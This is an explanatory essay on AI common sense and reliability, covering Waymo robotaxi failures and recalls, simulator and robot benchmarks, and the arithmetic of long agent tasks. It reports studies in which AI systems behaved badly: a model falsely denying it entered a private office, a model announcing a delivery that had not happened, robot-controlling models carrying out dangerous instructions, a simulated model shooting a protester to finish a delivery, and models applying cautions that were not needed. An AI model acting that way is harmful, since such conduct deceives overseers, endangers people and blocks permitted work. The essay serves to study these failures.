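The estimate relies on future driving resembling past driving, so it can be too low when a fleet moves to a new city or starts using freeways. It also depends on how finely engineers sort events. A log with one category for flooded roads has fewer one-off entries than a log with separate categories for puddles and fast-moving water. The estimate gives only the probability of a new event, not what the event will be or how much harm it could do.

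Another calculation, the rule of three, limits what anyone can conclude from a clean record. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. Setting this to 5% gives:

*e*<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. A car that has passed 300 sets of roadworks without a mistake could still fail at one in every hundred.

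In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The US average was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than that, driverless cars would have to cover this distance without a single death:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost that far, but mileage alone is not enough. The calculation requires that nobody died, whereas Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing it.

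Measuring how often less severe harms occur takes less driving. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three cities. The table applies the rule of three to each city.

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Such crashes | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
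| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, even the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate, so the result is convincing. The Atlanta result is weak evidence, because average human drivers would also cover 8.6 million miles without such a crash about 15% of the time.

### Failures in Waymo's fleet

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve round them.

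According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of a power outage. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution introduced in Waymo's early deployments. The outage produced so many of these requests that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

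A person driving through a blacked-out neighbourhood would realise after a junction or two that the next traffic light would probably be dark as well. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over, and then began supplying that context by updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so that cars could cross junctions with less hesitation.

Waymo had not prepared for so many requests at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in total. If 150 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes for an answer. Remote help relies on cars having trouble at different times, but a power cut affects all of them at once.

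On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

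A sensible driver knows that the surface of floodwater hides its depth and that moving water can carry a car, although people drive into floods too. Public information about the danger was also available. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* notes that two flash-flood warnings covered the San Antonio area that day.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because it owns the fleet, the recall meant changing how the vehicles operate. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. Like the warehouse owner keeping obstacles off the floor, this makes cars less likely to encounter deep water but doesn't improve their response to it. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering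 flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The pause suggests that the first restrictions were not enough.

Another recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the May cases to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

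Drivers know that a gap between two cones is not an entrance and that workers may be beyond it. In May, a Waymo drove through a construction zone with Elliot Slade inside. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police ahead and that the car sped up.

Waymo suspended freeway trips and updated the software in June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also let remote workers do more to help. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

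Despite the fix, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October to 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of Waymo's filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three days later three more cars drove into a coned-off zone. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, and the company then stopped carrying passengers on freeways elsewhere. It issued a new recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In late November it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

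Construction zones are common enough to appear on any list of driving hazards, but crews can arrange cones, signs, lorries and patrol cars in countless ways, so that single entry covers many rare situations. Testing a fix on some of these arrangements gives limited assurance about the others. Even if a system responded correctly in all of 1,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence).

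Some failures involved even more familiar events. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly when a police officer signalled it to wait at a junction. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that the software had not retained the instruction while the officer was out of view. A person would know that the officer was still there and the instruction still applied. Waymo completed an update to address this on 6 November.

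School buses are another example. American drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for the bus but then moved off too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the fleet in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA began investigating a year later whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

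In several of these failures, the car had already detected what mattered, such as the water or the officer's signal, so better sensors alone would not have prevented them. They are closer to the car-wash mistake, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it. The causes may differ, though, because a robotaxi's software differs from a chat assistant's.

### Elephants and painted walls

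Incidents on public roads show only what happened to go wrong. In a simulator, researchers can create odd events on purpose and compare each with an ordinary version of the same scene. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models from published research this way in CARLA, the standard simulator in this field.

Researchers built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a changed version that the models had not met in training. *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants* (Prada, 2026) describes one changed version in which an elephant crosses the road. The researchers did not test any company's robotaxis, despite that title.

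The models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their rates on the ordinary routes. The table shows the results for the four strongest models and for a program of hand-written rules.

| | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% |

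The hand-written program did well, which shows that the changed routes were passable. But it did well because Gerstenecker and colleagues knew about these situations in advance and had extended its rules to cover them. It also received exact information from the simulator instead of relying on sensors.

The painted wall was the hardest case. It blocked the entire road, and four of its five versions carried a full-size picture of a road. All four models' scores, which combine success with quality of driving, fell from about 100 to 0. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and correctly identified a car in the picture. TransFuser++ failed to react even though it also has lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

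Other tests suggest that the models had learned cues that usually accompany an obstacle, without learning that a car cannot drive through occupied space. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator. It scored 100 at a construction site with cones, but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles.

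The models performed better when the right response was familiar. Their average score fell by 7.2% when an unusual object required only ordinary slowing or stopping, but by 53.6% when the situation called for unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or following people on foot. The models tended to keep following the lane when they should have stopped and waited.

This is good evidence that these seven models rely on shortcuts, because each pair of routes differs only in the change under study. It is much weaker evidence about commercial cars. The models learned from a narrow set of simulated situations, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to real roads. They also didn't test human drivers, some of whom might be fooled by a realistic enough picture of a road.

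### The safety record

Waymo's cars have entered floods and closed lanes, but they have also had far fewer injury crashes than would be expected of human drivers. Waymo compared its 271.3 million miles with human driving in the same cities. It counted 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. There were about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark. The difference was greatest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It was smaller for rear-end collisions, at 88 compared with an expected 169.

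The benchmark comes from police reports. Waymo raised the count of human injury crashes to allow for the roughly 32% that nobody reports, but didn't adjust the human counts of serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because the benchmark leaves out freeways, the comparison provides little evidence about the roads where cars entered construction zones.

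The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

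The study is limited by its reliance on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily and on the researchers' judgement of which crashes to count. The results also vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The data included no fatal crashes, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death only shows that the death rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the US average RAND used.

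Still, Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on city streets, as measured by two different methods. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile has been falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

Driverless cars can have a good safety record and still make foolish mistakes because most human crashes don't come from strange events. IIHS president David Harkey points out that people can be impaired, drowsy or distracted. A computer avoids those problems on every ordinary mile, and this can outweigh the harm from occasional blunders that no alert adult would make. The record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs an adult's common sense before it can drive with nobody at the wheel.

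When one person misreads a line of cones, other drivers usually don't repeat the mistake. But Waymo's cars share their software, so seven of them entered closed lanes on the same day. A flaw that rarely matters can therefore cause many failures at once under the right conditions, and past averages are a poor guide to how bad those failures will be.

### What a general-purpose agent could copy

Waymo's cars depend on several arrangements that reduce the need for common sense. Engineers could copy some of them for an agent that handles email, files and payments, but most of them work less well when tasks vary widely.

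The cars drive only in chosen cities and, according to Quartz (2026), only on roads mapped in advance. IIHS classes them as Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. No existing car can drive itself under all conditions. A company can restrict an agent similarly, for instance by letting it issue refunds only below a set amount. This can work well, but each restriction makes the agent less general. Household robots benefit less from such restrictions because every home is different.

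A map gives a car information about lanes and junctions before it arrives, and a description of a company's databases and rules can do the same for an agent. Both go out of date, and the information the system needs is often about the temporary changes they leave out, such as a lane closed overnight.

Stopping is often easier for a software agent than for a self-driving car. The agent can usually pause without blocking anyone, and it can try a change on a copy of the files first. But it cannot take back an email or a payment, and stopping halfway through a transfer of records may leave them in a worse state.

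Remote help is harder to provide for AI agents than for driverless cars. A remote worker may be able to judge a junction from a few camera images, but someone asked about the fortieth step of an agent's task may first have to read the previous thirty-nine. An agent service could also face a surge of requests, as Waymo did in San Francisco. If a popular website changed its login page, thousands of agents might ask for help within minutes.

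Fleet updates are the most promising practice to copy. Waymo's engineers learn from a failure in one car and then change every car, as they did on the day of the San Antonio flood. Unlike a car learning during a trip, this relies on people to find the cause and decide what to change. Language model developers can also update the model or its harness for all users at once.

The failures are hard to find. US law requires Waymo to report crashes, and people readily notice a car in a river, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months, and a customer who notices it may not want to share the file. The failures would also be more varied than Waymo's. If 4,000 of 10,000 known failures were one of a kind (these figures are also invented), the Good–Turing estimate would put the chance that the next failure is of a new kind at 40%, and fixing every failure in the log would do little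 to prevent new kinds.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes serious damage in no more than one task in 10,000, an operator would need to run it on about 30,000 representative tasks without any serious damage. A new version of the model could behave differently, so the operator would have to repeat the test.

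## From a correct answer to a correct physical action

Driving takes only a few kinds of movement, and a car that misjudges a flood still carries out its software's steering and braking commands. Housework takes many more kinds of movement, and a robot can have a correct plan for handling a pan of soup and still spill it.

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put the leftover soup in the fridge. Its software has to work out from camera images which pan holds the soup, where the handles are and whether the lid is on. Steam, glare or a tea towel over a handle can cause a mistake at this stage.

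The robot also needs a model of where things are, including things it can't see. For example, the model may have to include that the fridge is behind the robot, the top shelf is full, and the robot's left hand still holds a ladle. The model becomes wrong if someone moves the pan while the robot is facing away, or if the software loses track of the ladle.

The robot then makes a plan. It should open the fridge before lifting the pan, because it can't open the door with both hands on the pan. The request didn't mention the door, and unstated constraints like this matter most during planning. A plan can also include every necessary step but put them in the wrong order.

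The robot has to turn the instruction "lift the pan" into a series of small changes in the angle of each joint. As it moves, its grip can slip, the pan can tilt, or an elbow can knock a glass off the counter. Afterwards the robot has to check that the pan is on the shelf and the door is shut, because otherwise the door may stay open all night.

When a robot spills soup, the result alone doesn't show which stage failed. The spill suggests poor common sense if the robot tried to open the fridge with its hands full, but not if a motor overheated.

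### Planners and controllers

Many robots divide this work between two models. A language model, the planner, uses the request and the images to choose the next step, such as "pick up the pan". A vision-language-action model, the controller, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It has learned these movements mainly from recordings of robots doing similar tasks.

Speed is one reason to separate choosing a step from controlling the robot's movements. A language model can take several seconds to choose a step, but a robot arm needs new commands many times a second. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Helix, a system from the robotics company Figure in which a slow model guides a fast one that runs 200 times a second.

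Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) observed in *Butter-Bench* that robotics companies were using planners much smaller than the best language models. They concluded that movement was limiting demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher, and that planning would matter more once movement improved. If they were right, the robots of 2025 struggled with housework mostly because of poor movement, although their planners could also have lacked common sense.

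### A planner without arms

To test planning alone, Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. The robot's own software drew the map and avoided obstacles. The language model chose one action at a time, such as driving a set distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message.

The robot's job was to deliver butter to someone. The researchers tested five parts of the job separately and then the whole delivery, and each of six models tried each task five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand also used a web page to steer the robot, with the same tools as the models.

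| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
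| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

People used the same robot, so its body can't explain the gap between their results and the models'. Missing common sense explains part of it. A delivery needs someone to receive it, but in 30 attempts no model noticed that the recipient was gone and asked where they were. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and headed back to its dock six seconds later.

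Other failures came from poor spatial skills. When the robot could travel at most four metres at a time, the models often picked points in a straight line towards the target, even through walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% score on this task to luck, since failed attempts sometimes let the robot drift round the corner. In the butter-bag task, the same model tentatively identified the right bag and turned for a better view, but it lost track of where it was and gave up. This counted as a failure, although looking again before answering is often sensible.

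The models also tried to take the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. The researchers point out that nobody could list every such limit for a more complex robot, which is McCarthy's qualification problem applied to the robot's own body. In another incident, a model sensibly decided to warn people about some stairs and approached the stairs to take a picture, but it controlled the robot so poorly that the robot went off the edge.

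Extra training for robotics didn't obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further to reason about physical space, averaged 27%. But it may have started from a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. With only five attempts per task, one success changes a model's score on that task by 20 percentage points. All six models date from 2025, and the results are weak evidence of what their successors can do.

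### Losing track of the kitchen

A delivery robot has little to remember about its surroundings, but a cook has to keep track of many objects that change. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models can do this in a simulated kitchen defined entirely by rules, with 77 actions and 262 objects drawn from online recipes.

A model reads one of 100 recipes and writes a full list of actions. A program then carries them out one by one, updating its record of where everything is and what state it is in. Each action has conditions. For example, the robot must have empty hands to grab something.

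The program distinguishes immediate failures, which block an action, from latent failures, which spoil the result without blocking any action. A plan to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge causes an immediate failure. If the robot slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad, it causes a latent failure that makes the salad unsafe. Some latent failures are irreversible. A cook can add forgotten salt to soup later but cannot remove the bacteria from the salad.

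The table shows the percentage of plans with each kind of failure for the three strongest models. The last column shows the results after the model checked its draft against a list of common problems and corrected it.

| | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Any failure after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 20% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 24% | 65% |
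| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 28% | 56% |

So the best model wrote a flawless plan for only 17% of the recipes. That is partly because the plans are long, at 26.6 actions on average. If a model got each action right 93.5% of the time, and errors were independent, its chance of a flawless plan of average length would be:

0.935<sup>26.6</sup> ≈ 0.17

The models might do better in a real kitchen than the immediate failures suggest. They wrote each plan without seeing the result of any action, whereas a robot that reaches for a knife with full hands has a chance to notice and put something down. The program may also fail a plan for omitting a step that any cook would take for granted.

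Latent failures are more worrying, because the robot gets no signal that anything is wrong. Checking cut GPT-5.4's latent failures from 56% of plans to 14%. The model evidently had knowledge it hadn't used, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when instructions helped it answer the car-wash question. But the checklist named food safety, appliances and missing steps, so people had already told the model what to look for. Lu and colleagues also had models reason about the state of the kitchen before each action, which reduced latent failures by up to 72%.

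### The same model in text and in control

A model may describe the right behaviour when it reads about a situation but behave differently when it has to act. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then through a simulated robot. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

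The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations of another situation, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Handing a toddler a knife means either misreading the scene or failing to think about what toddlers do with knives. Entering an office and then denying it is a problem of honesty, because whoever does it may understand the scene well. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, and they warn that the figures don't reflect real-world rates. The figures do show that a model's good written answer is poor evidence of what the same model will do with a robot.

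### Common sense or obedience

In September 2026, Robocurve, a company that tests robots, used real robot arms to study a simpler kind of failure. Its test, RoboHarm, used five instructions that a careful person would refuse: to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, place a power bank in a pot of water, and pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Each of three AI systems received each instruction 20 times, for a total of 300 trials.

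According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times on safety grounds, always in response to the doll instruction. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, refused twice, once with the burner and once with the power bank. Fable completed 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted, and Astra completed 60 of 97. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, completed 6 of 71. It has no way to refuse in words, so its low completion rate reflects a lack of skill rather than caution.

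News reports disagree about whether Astra refused to stab the doll. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, from Czech public television, reports one refusal, while Tom's Hardware counts no safety refusals in the doll test. Both could be right if Astra declined once for a reason other than safety, which would also explain why Tom's Hardware counts 19 attempts with the doll instead of 20.

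The doll task is the least useful of the five as a test of common sense. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so a sensible person might do it if there were a reason. It is also the only task whose instruction names a violent act and the only one with a human-like target. Tom's Hardware notes that the test can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the target.

In the other four, the danger is hidden in an ordinary request. "Put the can on the burner" is harmless if the can holds beans, but here it holds compressed air, and the robot has to notice that. A system that complies may have missed the danger, which would be a failure of common sense. Or it may have seen the danger and been too obedient, like a worker who mixes bleach with ammonia on the boss's orders, knowing that the mixture gives off toxic gas.

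RoboHarm's counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a comparison with refusals in text is. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested language models on similar tasks. Six of them refused 72% of requests in text but refused in only 18% of 612 trials with a real arm. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither refused in any trial with the real arm.

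To test whether the written requests had made the danger more obvious, the researchers gave models the same list of objects in both settings. The models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples and the toaster task in 53 of 70 when responding to text that described a robot. They never refused either task when controlling the arm. The paper concludes that the models' training to refuse harmful requests does not carry over to robot control, and that missing information is not the cause.

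*SayDo* (2026), which compared text and robot versions of the same tasks, found that the models mostly noticed the hazard. This is evidence against the possibility that a model overlooks danger while working out positions and angles, and it suggests that obedience explains more of the compliance than ignorance does. Obedience doesn't explain the knife and the toddler, where Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that models misunderstood what was around them.

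Caution doesn't prove good judgement either. In *SayDo* scenes that were harmless or offered a safe alternative, the GPT models, and to a lesser degree Claude Fable 5.2, behaved as if certain kinds of scene always called for caution. Models in CORE-100 similarly applied constraints that weren't there. *SayDo* suggests adding a monitor that checks each pouring or placing action against records before the arm moves. This could work well for bleach, but somebody would have to record each hazard first.

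For now, robots' clumsiness prevents some of the harm. ČT24 reports that Fable got the screwdriver into the toaster in 6 of 20 trials and Astra in 7 of 20, and that most of the other attempts failed for lack of skill. This protection will disappear as robots become more skilful. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that RoboHarm used only one wording per instruction, so other phrasings might produce more or fewer refusals.

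A robot can cause harm that nobody requested. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that also had a gun. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery.

The protester is an unanticipated obstacle, and "don't shoot people" is a very clear unstated constraint. Nobody told the model to shoot, so obedience can't excuse it. But Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and a version of Astra never shot anyone, so this isn't a general limit of language models. The scene was also a simulation, and the models may have treated it like a video game.

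### A general model that moves the arms itself

The split between planner and controller rests on the assumption that a language model can't produce good movements. That was largely true until September 2026, when Zhang and colleagues tested whether three language models could control a robot with no vision-language-action model in between and no extra training for robots.

The researchers tested the model on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received three camera views, the current positions of the arms and a record of its previous actions. It replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software, with no machine learning, calculated the joint movements needed to reach the target, carried them out and reported how far the arm ended up from the target. The model then received new images and chose again, up to 100 times.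 It had no "pick up" or "put down" command, and the simulator didn't provide the objects' locations.

Astra came first, ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the 40, and GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model.

| | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0.00% |
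| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0.00% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the task. It arranged the largest number in 60% of trials and solved an equation in 40%, while no specialised model exceeded 5% on either. Astra did worse than the best specialised model on tasks that needed skilled movement. It built a tower in 2% of trials and poured liquid into a cup in 4%, compared with 78.7% and 42% for the best specialised model. Astra once knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for the next block.

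A task based on mahjong shows the difference most clearly. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra select the correct tile, the one that matched its opponent's play, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. A specialised model succeeded 90% of the time, so the arms were capable of the task.

The overall lead is narrow, and the comparison slightly favours Astra because the language models received a written description of each task and how the simulator would score it. The researchers didn't rerun the specialised models with that text. A simulator is also more forgiving than a workshop. In tests on real hardware, some of the language models' unsafe actions damaged equipment.

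Other teams found that Astra could control robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite *Astranomy*, a study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang at the chip company NVIDIA, as further evidence that Astra beat the best specialised models at handling objects. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 110 of 167 attempts without seeing any examples. Most of the tasks involved picking things up or handing them over. It failed all 17 attempts at the hardest task, picking between tables.

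The studies disagree about whether demonstrations help. On the four tasks that *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers fully both with and without demonstrations, they raised Astra's success from 85 of 120 attempts to 109 of 120. Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit from a single demonstration. *VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten demonstrations of each task helped Astra less than they helped a specialised model. The tasks and the number of demonstrations differ too much between studies for these results to settle whether demonstrations help.

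*VICTR* concludes that Astra already reasons and plans well about handling objects, and that carrying out the movements is the bottleneck. Sharrock and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year earlier, but Astra both plans the movements and carries them out. The finding also undermines the broad claim that a language model's knowledge cannot guide physical action. Astra's knowledge often guided its actions well enough to beat models built for the purpose, although Astra still failed more than three quarters of the time on RoboDojo.

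### Hands, data and transfer

A robot with perfect judgement would still face some of these obstacles. In RoboHarm, which used arms that sell for $2,999 each, 25 of the 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. A person steering the arms by remote control would have had the same trouble. Limited strength and reach would also remain obstacles, since a robot that correctly identifies a pan as heavy may still be unable to lift it.

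Slow decisions are another obstacle. In a typical doll trial, Astra needed 15 decisions and 107 seconds. At that pace it can't catch a glass that has started to slip, even if it can predict exactly what will happen when the glass lands. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra miss an object on a moving conveyor belt for a related reason.

Some failures are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe Astra's errors in lifting height and angle of approach as limits of "physical commonsense", meaning an implicit grasp of contact, force and collision. An adult carrying a full cup knows that it will spill if it tilts and has the skill to keep it level, but only the knowledge is common sense as the term is usually used. The researchers say they can't tell from their observations whether Astra's errors came from missing physical knowledge, poor perception or the limits of the commands it could give.

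Specialised models have a different weakness, caused by their training data. Language models learn from internet-scale text, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) explains that specialised models still depend on the robot data they were trained on, which limits their success on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. Success with objects, places or tasks outside the training data is called transfer.

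Reliability is therefore highest where little transfer is needed. In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI put reliability at over 99% for warehouse picking and about 52% for the "Olympic" tasks of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It also found that developers had rarely demonstrated transfer. A warehouse robot repeats one kind of movement in a place its owner controls, so its record is weak evidence of how it would perform in a stranger's kitchen.

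Specialised models show the same weakness on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks. None of the nine with the highest overall scores succeeded in more than about 4% of those trials, compared with 31% for Astra. A general model's broad knowledge seems to help it transfer to new tasks in a way that robot data doesn't, but the model lacks the precision that robot data provides.

An obvious response is to combine Astra with a specialised model, as the Galbot Team (2026) did in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Astra corrected the target of a task and prepared the contact between gripper and object, and then the specialised model took over. The combination succeeded in 48% of trials on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, a figure that isn't comparable with Astra's score on the full set. A similar combination reached 38.7% on household tasks that required a robot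 to move around as well as handle objects. Astra did much better when the robot only had to find its way. It followed 92% of spoken-style route instructions and found the right object in 82% of searches, though often after long detours.

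## Noticing failure and recovering during long tasks

A robot that takes a wrong turn can still reach its goal if its software notices the mistake and turns it round. Long tasks depend on this ability, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is:

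0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the agent makes just as many mistakes but catches and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage:

0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90

In general, if *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *r* is the share of errors the agent repairs, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>

By this formula, cutting errors by 90% helps exactly as much as repairing 90% of them. Recovery matters more in practice because even a careful agent can't prevent every error. However well it plans an order, the supplier may run out of stock or the website may change its login page. The agent can respond to such obstacles only after they appear.

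Even the agent that repairs nine errors in ten is back to a 37% chance of success over 1,000 steps. Checking can also do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers. If checking spoils 1% of the correct steps in the example above, the chance of completing 100 steps falls to about 33%, which is worse than not checking.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but one error can lead to others. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that gave models the knowledge and plans they needed for a long task. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors made later ones more likely. With reasoning switched on, the model Qwen3 was still about as accurate at the hundredth turn.

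### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, and its later figures show faster growth. By May 2026, the strongest models' horizons were too long to measure reliably with METR's tasks, which are reliable only up to 16 hours.

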